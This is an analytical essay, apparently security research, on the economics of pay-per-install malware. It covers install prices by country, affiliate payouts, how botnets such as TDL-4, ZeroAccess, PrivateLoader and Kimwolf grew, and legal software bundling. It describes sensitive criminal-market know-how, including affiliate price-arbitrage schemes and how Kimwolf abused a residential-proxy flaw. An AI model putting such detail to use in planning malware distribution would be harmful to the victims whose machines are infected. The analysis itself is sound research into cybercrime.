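Karthick M and colleagues summarise the clicks, the installs and $4.67 million in revenue together, in an account of an operation that lasted more than five years. It would be natural to read all of these as five-year totals. The installs almost certainly are not. The payouts for May to October 2020, divided by the average payment per install, give

$130,560.53 / $0.0693 ≈ 1.88 million,

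which is the total number of documented installs. The simplest explanation is that all of those installs took place in the same six months, at a rate of about 10,000 a day. TechRadar's *Pakistani-based malware empire 'punished' software pirates with infostealers* attributes them only to "the documented period", and reports that the network tracked installs in 2020 but concentrated on downloads in later years. That change would explain why the install count stops. It is also possible that CloudSEK divided six months of payouts by installs from a longer period, in which case the true payment per install was higher.

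Dividing clicks by installs gives about 239 clicks for each infection, but this ratio is meaningless as a measure of how well the lures worked if the clicks accumulated over several years and the installs over six months. CloudSEK names Lumma, Meta and AMOS as infostealers that the network spread, and SpyCloud saw several infostealers on SpaxMedia in early 2024, but those observations do not establish what InstallBank's affiliates put on people's computers in 2020.

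### An estimate of ten million victims

The $4.67 million figure is less certain than the payouts. ITPro's *Warning issued as new Pakistan-based malware group hits millions globally* calls it an estimate of lifetime revenue, while Ravi, CloudSEK's director of products, who co-wrote the report, described it as "tracked income". At the 2020 rate, five years of payouts to affiliates would have totaled about $1.3 million. The larger figure could still be right if the business grew or kept a large margin.

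CloudSEK also estimates that the network may have had more than 10 million victims. Digital Terminal connects this number to an average resale price of $0.47 for one victim's stolen data, and dividing the network's revenue of $4.67 million by $0.47 gives about 9.9 million. If CloudSEK reached its estimate this way, it used the price of something the network doesn't normally sell. The network sells installs, and its buyers are normally the ones who sell the stolen data, so the resale price is a poor guide to how many installs the network sold.

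Using a different price changes the estimate greatly. If the whole $4.67 million had gone to affiliates at the 2020 average price, it would have paid for about 67 million installs. That estimate isn't credible either, because it ignores the service's own share and any change in rates, and one computer can account for several installs. The figure of 1.88 million installs is much better supported, because it comes from the service's records and agrees with its payouts.

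Press coverage can introduce further errors. ITPro reports that the group also attacked Indian government, finance and defence targets before India's Independence Day. Digital Terminal attributes those attacks to separate hacktivists and other groups, which CloudSEK was investigating at the same time.

Even an accurate copy of the ledger records only what the network paid affiliates, not what buyers paid the network, so researchers cannot use it to calculate the profit on an install. The customer database that police seized from Smokeloader's operator may be closer to a record of what buyers paid.

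## What does an infected machine cost, and why does the country matter?

An infected machine has two prices. A buyer pays the service to install software on it, and the service pays the affiliate who supplied it. Criminals usually quote both prices in US dollars per thousand installs. Nearly all published figures are prices that sellers advertise to buyers, and records of actual payments are rare.

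Caballero and colleagues took their 2010–11 prices from three sellers' websites. They don't link these sites to the four services they infiltrated, so the prices and deliveries they report may come from different businesses. The Hacker News gives a 2022 price list that Sekoia found in ruzki's advertisements on a criminal forum. Ruzki sold installs in bundles of 1,000 and charged by region. The recorded payments are InstallBank's payouts to affiliates in 2020, which averaged $69.30 per thousand installs, according to Digital Terminal.

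Prices from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. SiliconANGLE's *Malware-as-a-service turns Android hacking into a plug-and-play business* (2025) reports that criminals sell bulk access to infected Android phones at prices that depend on location, but gives no price per phone. Trend Micro's *Appendix* on the Russian-speaking criminal underground describes malicious installs as widely offered and in high demand, but also gives no price. The only recent figure comes from TecnetOne's *Hackers infect devices with malware by charging 100 pesos*, an undated post on a security vendor's blog. Buyers on the service it describes choose a country, an operating system and a number of devices, then name a price per install, starting at $5.

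| Date | Machines | Price per thousand | Whose price | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | US and Britain | $100–180 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | Caballero and colleagues |
| 2010–11 | Other European countries | $20–160 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | Caballero and colleagues |
| 2010–11 | Rest of the world | Under $10 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | Caballero and colleagues |
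| May–October 2020 | InstallBank, all countries | $69.30 (average) | Paid to affiliates | Recorded | Digital Terminal |
| 2022 | Ruzki, worldwide mix | $70 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | The Hacker News |
| 2022 | Ruzki, Europe | $300 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | The Hacker News |
| 2022 | Ruzki, US | $1,000 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | The Hacker News |
| Undated | Country of the buyer's choice | From $5,000 | Asked of buyers | Advertised | TecnetOne |

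Ruzki's price for American machines is 5.6 to 10 times the 2010–11 price. Inflation explains little of this, since US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period. But the later list comes from one seller, who may have charged more than others. The order is similar in both lists, with American machines at or near the top and European ones usually in the middle.

The $5 minimum is five times ruzki's price for an American machine and apparently applies to any country. The product may not be the same, though. The service also infects phones and Macs, and TecnetOne says the service starts new advertising and spam campaigns for each order, so the buyer may be paying for new infections instead of a share in old ones. One blog post is too little evidence to conclude that prices have risen since 2022.

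### What 10,000 machines would cost

At 2010–11 prices, 10,000 American machines would have cost between $1,000 and $1,800, and 10,000 of the cheapest machines, mostly in Asia, would have cost $70 to $80. At ruzki's prices, 10,000 machines would have cost $10,000 if they were American, $3,000 if they were European, and $700 if they came from his worldwide mix.

The worldwide mix can't have contained many American machines, if ruzki's customers really paid these prices. For $1,000, a customer could have either 1,000 American installs or about 14,300 mixed ones. If more than 7% of the mixed installs were American, the second purchase would include over 1,000 American machines and all the others would be free. Nobody who did this sum would order the American bundle. Suppose that a share *u* of the mix is American and a share *e* is European. For a customer who wants both, the price list makes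 sense only if

1,000*u* + 300*e* ≤ 70.

A mix that was 10% European could therefore be at most 4% American. A buyer who needed American victims would have had to pay the higher price or buy many machines he didn't want.

### What buyers wanted from each country

Caballero and colleagues attribute the price differences to the supply of and demand for machines in each region. Demand depends on what a buyer can get out of a victim, which varies with the kind of malware. The researchers showed this by using milkers to record how often each malware family arrived in each country during August 2010.

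Rustock, a spam program, went to computers all over the world. A spam program needs little more than an internet address of its own, which computers in poor countries also have. Securitysuite, the fake antivirus program, went mainly to Europe and the United States. Its victims had to understand a warning in a particular language and then pay by a method the criminals could accept. An adware program and Ertfor, another fake antivirus family, also went mainly to those regions.

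Gleishug, which committed click fraud, went only to machines in the United States. The researchers don't explain why, but one likely reason is that advertisers pay more for American visitors, so a fake click from an American address earns more.

Services also paid affiliates more for installs in higher-priced regions. According to MIT Technology Review, they offered affiliates the most per install in Europe and the United States. SpyCloud found a similar practice in 2024 at SpaxMedia, which did not publish its rates but told website owners that they varied by the region of the install.

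Rustock's behaviour is odd if its operators paid these prices, because a spammer who can use any computer should buy the cheapest ones, not American ones. Perhaps Rustock's operators bought an unsorted mix, or wanted more machines than the cheap countries could supply. LoaderAdv kept download addresses for Rustock alone, which suggests a standing arrangement, possibly at an unadvertised price.

Some deliveries did not depend on the country. GoldInstall had two downloaders. One received a list of payloads that depended on its location, while the other carried a fixed list and fetched the same programs wherever it ran. The second would have been no use to a customer who wanted victims in one country.

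### Where machines are plentiful

Asian machines may have been cheap because affiliates infected so many of them or because few buyers wanted them, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

The Hacker News cites a study by the security company Bitsight that found significant numbers of PrivateLoader infections in India and Brazil in July 2022. Ruzki advertised no separate price for either country, so he presumably sold those machines in the $70 mix. Affiliates who rely on pirated software find victims wherever many people look for it, whether or not those people have much money.

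Infected American machines were not scarce. In the first half of 2025, the security company Rapid7 found that the United States had the most victims in the stolen data on Russian Market, a site that sells infostealer logs, followed by Argentina and Brazil. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) examined 1.8 million victim files that criminals had shared online in 2019 and 2020. The victims came from nearly every country. Niger, France and Australia, which have little in common economically, were among the countries with unusually many victims for their number of internet users.

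This suggests that demand accounts for much of the American premium. However, the counts partly depend on demand, because affiliates look for victims in the countries where services pay them most. Machines in the United States could therefore be harder to infect even though many of them are infected.

Some countries are missing from the market for other reasons. Nurmi and colleagues also collected about half a million listings from Genesis Market, which sold access to individual victims until the FBI seized its main web address in 2023. They found no victims from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. They infer that the operators worked from Russia, where the authorities tolerate cybercriminals who leave Russians alone. If so, the operators had reason to avoid Russian machines regardless of price.

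### Country or keyboard?

The 2011 findings do not hold for every downloader. In 2018 and 2019, Labrèche and colleagues made their test machines appear to be in ten locations, including the United States, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh. They found no statistically significant difference between countries in what the machines received.

In the spring of 2018, machines with a Portuguese keyboard layout received a payload called Banload more than twice as often as machines with a Russian or Chinese one. Banload is banking malware that is most active in Brazil. Its operators may find keyboard layout a better guide than location, since Brazilians travelling abroad still have Brazilian bank accounts.

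The experiment covered only two families of downloader, and the researchers did not establish that either belonged to a service charging by country. It also produced few payloads to compare. In a year of tests, the researchers collected 3,608 malicious files, of which 318 were Banload. They could easily have missed a modest preference for one country, and the keyboard result comes from a small number of infections. I would not use this study to dismiss the country differences of 2010, which Caballero and colleagues saw at services that advertised to the same criminal market. The study does show that an internet address is only one way of choosing victims.

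### One machine, several sales

A service that sells each machine several times can pay an affiliate more than it charges any one buyer. Suppose a service pays affiliates $150 per thousand American machines and charges each buyer $100 per thousand. If it sells each machine to three buyers, it collects $300 per thousand and has $150 left before its other costs.

An affiliate can profit from this price gap without infecting any machines himself. He pays a rival service its usual $100 to install his copy of the downloader on 1,000 machines, then collects $150 from the service that owns the downloader. That service can then sell each machine three times.

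If he buys the installs from his own service, it charges him $100 and then pays him $150 for machines it already had. The service loses $50 and gains no new machines, so it has good reason to check for duplicates before paying.

These prices are invented, but the two LoaderAdv affiliates whom Caballero and colleagues caught buying installs seem to have tried both schemes. One bought from GoldInstall and spread his downloader in the United States, Canada and Europe, where a price gap would be worth the most. The other bought from LoaderAdv itself and chose Europe and Brazil. Two GoldInstall affiliates were also GoldInstall customers.

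A third GoldInstall affiliate, with the identifier "e4u", bought from both services. LoaderAdv did business as Earning4U at the time, so the affiliate may have been LoaderAdv's own gang collecting payouts from a competitor. The researchers think it was more likely an ordinary affiliate exploiting the price differences.

Some services may let buyers compete on price. Unit 42 says the operation it found in 2026 auctions access to multiple buyers, but it reports no bids or prices.

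Real prices also suggest why a service would want more than one buyer. Ruzki charged $70 per thousand installs for its worldwide mix, and InstallBank paid its affiliates an average of $69.30 per thousand. A service with both prices would keep 70 cents per thousand if it sold the installs to one buyer, and $70.70 if it sold the same installs to two. The figures are close only by coincidence, since they come from different businesses two years apart, but they are the nearest thing to a comparison between what buyers paid and what affiliates received.

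### The case against advertised prices

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio of Microsoft Research argued that advertisements are a poor guide to what criminals earn. They wrote about open chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers, passwords and infected computers. Sellers there asked between 50 cents and $12 for a card number that might give access to thousands of dollars. Herley and Florêncio wanted to know why anyone would sell something supposedly so valuable for so little.

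Their answer starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose that quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*. At a price *p*, only goods of quality below *p* come onto the market, so their average quality is *p*/2. A buyer who knows this will pay no more than

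1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*,

which is less than the asking price. No sale takes place at any price, although every item has a buyer who would gladly have paid enough for it.

The chat channels also had "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio treat the risk of meeting one as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a working card number yields $35 of fraud and sells for $3.50, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If a share *r* of the sellers are rippers, then

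35(1 − *r*) − 3.50 = 3.50,

so *r* is 0.8. Four out of five sellers could be cheats and buyers would still come. The $35 is an assumption, so this is an illustration of how a low price can arise and not a measurement of dishonesty.

Criminals can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they know. The paper therefore predicted two tiers, with organised gangs making most of the profit and newcomers trading with strangers in public. If this is right, public prices mostly describe the lower tier.

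Averages of advertised prices are also unreliable because sellers who ask too much and sell little raise the average the most, and worthless goods count as much as real ones. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale. Advertisements can also use one word for very different goods. Trend Micro reproduces one advertisement with "access" for sale from $1 and another from a buyer offering at least $500 for "access".

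### Does the argument apply to installs?

Part of Herley and Florêncio's argument applies well here. They compare a commonly quoted price of $1 a day to rent a machine in a botnet with the earnings of a spam campaign that other researchers had measured from inside. The campaign used about 75,000 machines and made $2,731.88 in 26 days, or about 50 cents per machine per year. If an American machine really earned $1 a day, nobody would have sold an install on it for 10 to 18 cents in 2010–11. The install price is much easier to believe than the rental price.

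A buyer can discover fraud more easily with installs than with stolen card numbers, because his own malware counts its victims. He can therefore avoid a ripper after the first purchase. But the count doesn't show how good the machines are, so the lemons problem remains. A seller with fresh, uncrowded machines has no good way to prove their quality and may not get a higher price for them.

There is also better evidence than in 2009 that deals were completed. The milkers received the buyers' programs from working services day after day, so the services were delivering something. Affiliates who bought installs to resell must have expected the seller to deliver and their own service to pay. InstallBank's ledger records payouts, so at least that service paid its affiliates. Affiliates elsewhere could not count on being paid, which is why the forum that Stevens described listed the services that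 paid reliably.

The ledger also limits how misleading the cheapest prices are likely to be. Herley and Florêncio found exaggerations that were often twentyfold or more. If buyers had really paid a twentieth of ruzki's $70, a thousand worldwide installs would have cost $3.50. A service that paid affiliates at InstallBank's rate would then need to sell each machine to about 20 buyers just to cover the payouts. Some machines receive enough malware to make that possible, but a business would struggle to depend on it.

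The ledger is much less useful for checking the highest prices. The published average combines every country, so it can't confirm that American machines brought in more, let alone that anyone paid ruzki $1,000 for a thousand of them. The American price in 2022 is still only one seller's advertised price, although that seller had a working product and a reputation to lose.

### What one victim sells for afterwards

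An infostealer's operator can sell the data he steals, and the prices give some idea of why he would pay for the install. Nurmi and colleagues found that 91% of the victims on Genesis Market had an asking price between $1 and $20, with a median of $5. The buyer got the victim's passwords and enough browser data to imitate the victim's logged-in sessions.

At the median price, 1,000 victims would be listed for $5,000. Ruzki asked $1,000 for the same number of American installs and $70 for a worldwide mix. The operator's profit would be smaller than the difference, because some installs yield nothing worth selling, some listings never sell, and the market may take a commission.

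Nurmi and colleagues say that these are asking prices, so the objections of Herley and Florêncio apply here too. Some evidence suggests that victims' data did sell for about this much. Nurmi and colleagues cite an estimate by Campobasso and Allodi that a Russian market for similar stolen profiles sold up to 700 a day for a total of up to $4,000, or about $5.70 each. Rapid7 found that victims' data on Russian Market typically cost around $10 in the first half of 2025, regardless of vendor.

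CloudSEK's average of $0.47 for a stolen log is far lower. Part of the gap may be because Genesis gave its customers a special browser for using the stolen sessions, while a log is only the raw data. At CloudSEK's average, selling one American victim's log would not cover the $1 that ruzki charged for the install.

The country had no effect on the price at Genesis. Nurmi and colleagues fitted a separate line for each country and found that the asking price instead followed the number of online services for which the victim's login was on sale:

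price = $0.05 × services + $6.26.

The average victim had 48 services, which gives a price of about $8.66. This price is higher than the median because a few victims were listed for much more, up to $350.

This is surprising given ruzki's price list, where an American machine cost more than 14 times as much as one from the worldwide mix. A likely reason is that the two customers know different things. Someone ordering installs can't see what is on the machines, so he uses the country to guess how much money and how many useful accounts the victims have. By the time a victim appears on Genesis, the infostealer has already copied the logins, so the seller can count them.

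## How much of botnet growth was bought?

The best-known evidence comes from Caballero and colleagues. The malware they collected from pay-per-install services in August 2010 included 12 of the 20 families that FireEye had ranked as the most common that spring. The 20 families made up just under half of everything FireEye observed, and the 12 made up 31.7%. That is a narrower result than MIT Technology Review's headline about the study, which tied "most malware" to the pay-per-install market.

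| In the August 2010 harvest? | Families | Share of FireEye's observations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and a downloader | Hiloti, Alureon, Bredolab, Piptea, Virut | 9.0% |
| Yes, other malware | Palevo, Zbot, FakeRean, Rustock, Zlob, Opachki, Ertfor | 22.7% |
| Unclear | Onlinegames, Ldpinch, Renos | 8.2% |
| No | Autoit, Conficker, Buzus, Koobface, Storm 2.0 | 8.9% |

The three unclear names may not be malware families. The researchers asked FireEye about them and concluded that antivirus companies probably use them as catch-all labels.

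The five missing families include Conficker, which needed no distributor, and Storm 2.0, a spam program. An earlier Storm botnet had recruited victims by sending its own deceptive messages. But a family's absence doesn't prove that its operators never bought installs. In August 2010 the milkers covered only three services. FireEye classed Autoit, another missing family, as a downloader connected with the pay-per-install trade, so its operators may have dealt with other services.

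### What the 12 families prove

A malware family's presence in the harvest is good evidence that somebody paid to have it installed, but it doesn't show how many of its infections were bought. An operator who bought installs on 10,000 machines and infected a million by email would appear in the harvest just like one who bought every install. The number of downloads doesn't show the share either, because it depends on how often the milkers requested files.

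Four of the 12 (Palevo, Zbot, Alureon and Bredolab) were kits, so a single Zbot owner who bought installs would have put Zbot on the list, even if all the others relied on email.

The five downloaders are even harder to interpret because the buyer may have been an affiliate who hoped to resell the machines. Virut and Zlob also share their names with two of the services the researchers infiltrated, so some of what the milkers collected was probably the services' own software. Excluding Zlob and the five downloaders leaves six families, which account for 20.1% of FireEye's observations.

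The study establishes that buying installs was normal among successful malware operators in 2010, including some who ran very large botnets. Researchers need records from a botnet itself to find out how much of its growth was bought, and they obtained some for TDL-4 and ZeroAccess.

### TDL-4 paid by the thousand

TDL-4 was a botnet of Windows computers that manipulated search results and installed other criminals' malware. Its operators paid affiliates directly to spread it, without using a pay-per-install service. *TDL4*, an analysis on the security company Kaspersky's Securelist site, gives the rate as $20 to $200 per thousand installs, depending on the country. Affiliates could infect machines however they liked, and most planted the malware on pornography sites, pirate sites and file-storage services.

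Kaspersky's researchers worked out how infected machines communicated with TDL-4's control servers, then wrote requests to get statistics from three of the operators' databases. These showed that TDL-4 had infected 4,524,488 computers in the first three months of 2011, about 50,000 a day. At the advertised rates, that many installs would have cost between $90,000 and $905,000.

Nearly a third of the computers infected with TDL-4 were in the United States, and Kaspersky valued those at $250,000. Securelist presumes that this money went to TDL-4's creators. Kaspersky's press release *Promotion of TDSS botnet in US costs cybercriminals 250,000 dollars* treats it as money they spent, which makes more sense if they were paying the affiliates. The press release also states that the creators paid third parties to expand the botnet instead of doing it themselves. If so, practically all of TDL-4's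 growth was bought.

The locations of the infections support this. The databases showed no victims in Russia, which Securelist suggests was because affiliate programs didn't pay for Russian machines.

Securelist also treats 4.5 million as the size of the botnet, but that figure counts infections over three months, including machines that their owners later cleaned. The number active on any one day must have been lower.

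TDL-4's operators both bought and sold access to infected computers. In early 2011 the botnet installed nearly 30 other malicious programs, and customers could browse the internet anonymously through infected machines for about $100 a month. TDL-4 also deleted about 20 common rival programs from the computers it infected, which gave its operators some of the exclusive control of those machines that a pay-per-install service can't sell.

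Caballero and colleagues' milkers had also collected an earlier version of the family, under the name Tdss, from both LoaderAdv and GoldInstall. Its operators may have bought installs from these services as well as from their own affiliates, or one of those affiliates may have been buying installs to resell.

### ZeroAccess and the cost of turnover

ZeroAccess appeared in 2010 and made most of its money from click fraud. F-Secure's *ZeroAccess*, a case study in the security company's report on the second half of 2012, describes how the botnet's operators advertised on Russian forums for people who were better than they were at distributing malware. They paid $500 per thousand installs in the United States and progressively less for installs in Australia, Canada and Britain. Affiliates posted screenshots of their payments, which helped the operators recruit more affiliates.

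The American rate was two and a half times TDL-4's highest rate and well above the $100 to $180 that pay-per-install services had recently charged buyers. According to F-Secure, the operators could afford it because the machines earned them even more.

Reports of ZeroAccess's size vary because some count every infection and others count only the machines active at one time. The Register's *Crooks can milk '$100k a day' from 1-million-zombie ZeroAccess army* (2012), citing research by Sophos, reports more than 9 million infections by the latest version over its lifetime. Only about a million machines were available to the operators at once, because users kept cleaning their computers. SecurityWeek describes the 9 million as installations up to 30 August 2012, so a machine that caught ZeroAccess twice may count twice.

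Wyke (2013), in *Back Channels and BitCoins*, a conference talk by the Sophos researcher who studied the botnet, has the best figures on its growth. ZeroAccess's installer contacted a web counter on each new machine, and Wyke used this to estimate an average of 140,000 new infections a day in 2012. If the botnet held steady at a million machines, each one stayed for an average of about

1,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 7 days.

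The estimated stay would be longer if the counter included repeat infections or the botnet was larger. Wyke put the number of active machines in the "low seven figures" and the total in the tens of millions. Either way, the operators had to keep buying heavily to keep the botnet the same size.

The botnet's operators could probably afford to buy that many installs. If all 140,000 machines had been American, the affiliates would have earned $70,000 a day. The actual total was probably lower, because F-Secure found only 35% of infections in the United States. Wyke estimated the click-fraud income at $90,000 to $200,000 a day. That estimate is much less certain than the payout rate, because Sophos was describing what the botnet could earn at full capacity.

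SecurityWeek's *Millions of Home Networks Infected by ZeroAccess Botnet*, also citing Sophos, reports that click-fraud money paid for further installs and likens the business to a pyramid scheme. The comparison is inexact, because a pyramid scheme pays early members with later members' money, while ZeroAccess took its money from advertisers.

ZeroAccess machines reported an affiliate number to the botnet's operators every 15 minutes, which suggests that the operators credited nearly every infection to an affiliate. The botnet's decline after law enforcement disrupted it in December 2013 also suggests that it relied on affiliates to grow. The operators resumed click fraud in March 2014 but did not try to recruit new machines, according to Dell SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess Botnet Resumes Click Fraud Activity After Six-Month Break*. In nine days of January 2015, Dell's researchers saw only 55,208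 addresses taking part. The disruption may account for some of the decline, but a worm would have kept finding victims, as Conficker did after its operators lost control of it.

By then, the American share of the botnet had fallen to 4.6%, and Japan had the most infected machines. After the operators stopped paying extra for American computers, only the machines that nobody had cleaned remained in the botnet.

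### A million machines in 2023

The best recent counts for a pay-per-install service are for PrivateLoader. Tavares cites research that found more than a million infected computers in 2023, an average of almost 3,300 a day. He puts the rate in early 2024 at about 5,000 a day, which could have added up to nearly 2 million over the year.

The second figure is weaker than the first. Tavares took it from a social media post by the same researcher and an advertisement by the service, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate how many machines it could supply. He doesn't explain how the researcher made either count. His employer, Bitsight, could see only a small part of the botnet, so its data can't establish the total.

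| Botnet | Period | New infections a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDL-4 | January–March 2011 | About 50,000 | Operators' databases |
| ZeroAccess | 2012 | 140,000 | The malware's own install counter |
| PrivateLoader | 2023 | Almost 3,300 | Another researcher's count |
| PrivateLoader | Early 2024 | About 5,000 | A social media post and an advertisement |

PrivateLoader infected far fewer machines a day than the older botnets, but this does not mean the market had shrunk. TDL-4 and ZeroAccess each put one program on a machine for one operator, who then looked for ways to profit from it. PrivateLoader's operators sold installs on the machines it infected. Those machines received more than 2,300 different payloads in about a year, so a million infections could have supplied several million installs.

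PrivateLoader's operator may also have bought some of the botnet's growth, since he used Smokeloader and other downloaders to enlarge it. Tavares doesn't say how many machines the operator gained this way. A machine that passed from one downloader to another could appear in both botnets' counts, and adding such counts together would overstate how many computers the market had infected.

Infections from more recent loaders are hard to count as purchases. Recorded Future, which tracks criminals' servers, names infostealers as the main infection vector of 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) and describes a rapid turnover of loaders after the police operation of 2024. One newcomer, CastleLoader, appears to have served several groups, each with its own lures and delivery methods, which suggests that customers rented the loader and found their own victims. A criminal who rents a loader pays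 for software rather than infected machines, but reports on "malware-as-a-service" often don't separate renting loaders from buying installs.

### Botnets that find their own machines

Recorded Future's 2025 ranking of botnets is very different from FireEye's list, with Mozi first, followed by Mirai and Hajime. Mirai, which dates from 2016, scans the internet for routers, cameras and similar devices that still have factory passwords, then infects them directly. Criminals have built many variants from its published code. Operators don't have to pay affiliates for installs, because the devices accept connections from anyone on the internet.

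The two rankings can't show that self-spreading malware has displaced malware spread through paid installs. Recorded Future lists infostealers and loaders separately, so its ranking leaves out the families whose operators are most likely to buy installs, while FireEye ranked everything in one list. Neither ranking gives the share of infections that somebody paid for.

Some businesses infect some devices themselves and buy access to others. NSOCKS, a criminal residential proxy service, routes customers' traffic through ordinary people's devices so that it appears to come from their homes. At least 80% of its devices once came from Ngioweb, a botnet mainly of small-office routers and other connected devices. Recorded Future believes NSOCKS also obtains proxies from several outside providers. Customers can't easily tell which devices a criminal infected and which the service acquired from another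 supplier.

### Kimwolf and the rented way in

Kimwolf, a botnet that grew to about 2 million devices in late 2025, combined paid distribution with direct infection. About two-thirds of the devices were cheap Android TV boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site. These boxes usually sit behind a home router, where a scanner on the internet can't reach them.

Kimwolf's operators reached devices through IPIDEA, the largest residential proxy network at the time. IPIDEA had acquired devices partly by paying app developers for each download of an app that contained its code (The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA*, 2026). Google found the code in more than 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows programs (iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*). Some users had knowingly agreed to share their connection, but most didn't know they were sharing it. Other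 devices came with proxy software already installed.

Anyone could rent these proxies. A flaw in IPIDEA's filtering also let customers send commands to the device running the proxy, or to other devices in the same home. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, the main study of Kimwolf, found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted such commands without a password. Kimwolf typically infected a device within minutes of the device joining the pool.

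Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, found that new Kimwolf infections matched one for one the addresses IPIDEA was renting out. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the botnet had nearly doubled in a week in early December. After an attempt to shut down its control servers, it grew from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days.

The figure of 2 million devices is fairly well supported. XLab, a Chinese security company, independently estimated at least 1.8 million. Counting IP addresses would have greatly overstated the number of devices, because home connections change address frequently. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week.

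IPIDEA closed the flaw on 28 December and blamed it on an old testing module. Synthient found no sign that the company was involved with Kimwolf's operators, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* says IPIDEA enabled the botnet's creation.

Kimwolf's operators attacked devices from their own servers through rented proxies, and no source reports that one TV box infected another, so Kimwolf was not a worm by the definition used here. The operators paid for proxy access rather than installs, and with that access they could attack one device or a million. IPIDEA had already paid to bring many of those devices together. Kimwolf's growth therefore depended mostly on how many vulnerable devices were in the proxy pool, and much less on how many it had already infected or how much its operators could spend per machine.

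On 14 December, Synthient caught Kimwolf installing another company's proxy software on its victims' devices. The software sent its server a publisher number, much as a downloader reports its affiliate, and Synthient concluded that the operators were also collecting a fee for each install. They sold proxy bandwidth for cash up front too, and spent some of the proceeds on servers and programmers. Several larger proxy providers mixed Kimwolf's devices into their own pools. Income from existing infections could therefore help pay for new ones.

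Researchers disagree about who was behind Kimwolf. Unit 42 treats it as the Android version of Aisuru, a botnet of Linux devices active since August 2024, and attributes both to the same operators. KrebsOnSecurity had earlier made the same connection, but concluded from XLab's work that a different group probably ran Aisuru. If Unit 42 is right, the same group changed how it found machines when it moved from Linux devices to Android ones.

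### Why some operators buy

How much of a botnet's growth was bought depends largely on whether attackers can reach the devices directly. A camera with a factory password and an open connection to the internet takes almost no effort to infect, so an operator has little reason to pay someone else to do it. Infecting a home computer behind a router usually requires its user to download something first. Affiliates sell the work of arranging that download, which takes websites, lures and constant adjustment. TV boxes were also hard to reach directly until IPIDEA's flaw exposed them.

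Infecting machines directly is faster than buying installs, while it works. Conficker gained about as many new infections on its first day as ZeroAccess's affiliates produced in three days. But direct infection depends on a weakness that somebody may close, as IPIDEA did, whereas affiliates can change their methods and keep delivering installs.

Buying installs also suits people who lack the skill to spread malware themselves. Hammou describes the customers of pay-per-install services as mainly low to mid-tier criminals who want to distribute infostealers and downloaders. But capable programmers also bought installs, including the people behind TDL-4 and ZeroAccess. ZeroAccess's operators designed the peer-to-peer network it ran on, but still preferred to hire others to distribute it.

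Bought infections attract less attention on the network. Caballero and colleagues point out that a buyer can distribute malware at any time and keep the installs relatively quiet, whereas campaigns like Storm's needed careful design and timing. Scanning is easy to notice from outside, and Synthient's decoy devices recorded Kimwolf's attempts around the clock. On a victim's computer crowded with other installs, though, a bought infection may be more noticeable than one spread by other means.

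An operator's reason to buy installs also depends on how the botnet makes money. Nine of the ten botnets in Recorded Future's ranking were mainly for flooding websites with traffic, which a device in almost any country can do. Criminals who need victims in a particular country have more reason to buy, but they can buy only the victims the affiliates find. PrivateLoader let buyers choose a location, yet in Tavares's data its infections were more common in Africa, Asia and South America.

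## How does the legal bundling trade compare?

Companies can also buy installs openly. In commercial PPI, a company pays to have its program offered alongside something the user meant to download, such as a free media player. The installer sets up the media player and displays offers for other programs. If the user accepts an offer, that program's maker pays the PPI service, which passes part of the fee to an affiliate, as in the criminal market.

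Some buyers are ordinary software companies. Many others sell what security companies call potentially unwanted programs, which are not quite malware but few people would knowingly choose. These programs typically insert advertisements into web pages, redirect searches, or warn of made-up computer problems until the user pays $30 to $40.

Legal bundling was a much richer business than the criminal trade. One company reported revenue of $460 million in 2014, according to the main study of the trade from inside, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, by Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues. That is about a hundred times CloudSEK's estimate of what InstallBank and SpaxMedia took in over their whole existence.

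### Consent on paper

The legal trade depends on its consent screen, which could tell users very little. In one installer that Thomas and colleagues reproduce, a single "accept" button approved eight programs without explaining what any of them did. The networks decided how much consent to ask for, and their practices ranged from opt-out screens to silent installs. Caballero and colleagues had used silent installs to distinguish criminal services from legal ones. By that test, some commercial networks would count as both.

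Commercial services are also registered companies, so researchers can read their accounts. Kotzias and Caballero (2017), in *An Analysis of Pay-per-install Economics Using Entity Graphs*, used Spanish company records to study three operations that each ran a PPI service. Each operation had 15 to 32 companies but only one to six people in charge, and in one operation a single person managed all 21 companies. Most of the companies were shells with no staff, revenue or website. The operations used them to obtain code-signing certificates, which let Windows show who published a program. An operation that can sign under many names can keep going after antivirus companies learn to distrust one of them.

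The authorities that issue these certificates check who is applying. Kotzias (2019), in *A systematic empirical analysis of unwanted software abuse, prevalence, distribution, and economics*, found that the checks hinder malware somewhat but do not affect unwanted programs. This is probably because publishers of unwanted programs can apply through shell companies, which are real companies and can prove their identity.

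The networks published their terms too, and almost anyone could join. A prospective affiliate gave a name, a website and an estimate of daily installs. People on underground forums discussed dubious ways to get users to accept the bundles.

### A year of offers

Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, followed four of the largest networks from January 2015 to January 2016. They built milkers, like those used on the criminal services, that posed as a Windows 7 computer in the United States and requested offers every hour. The network's server sent back 5 to 50 offers, each with a link to a program and conditions for installing it. A real downloader would then check the computer against the conditions and display up to ten offers.

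The researchers collected 446,852 offers for 1,809 distinct files from 873 software families. They had to update each milker at most once during the year, which they take as a sign that the networks faced little outside pressure. They also checked the files on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from antivirus products. In an average week, at least one of 61 products flagged 59% of the families. A single verdict is a lenient threshold, and the share flagged varied widely between networks.

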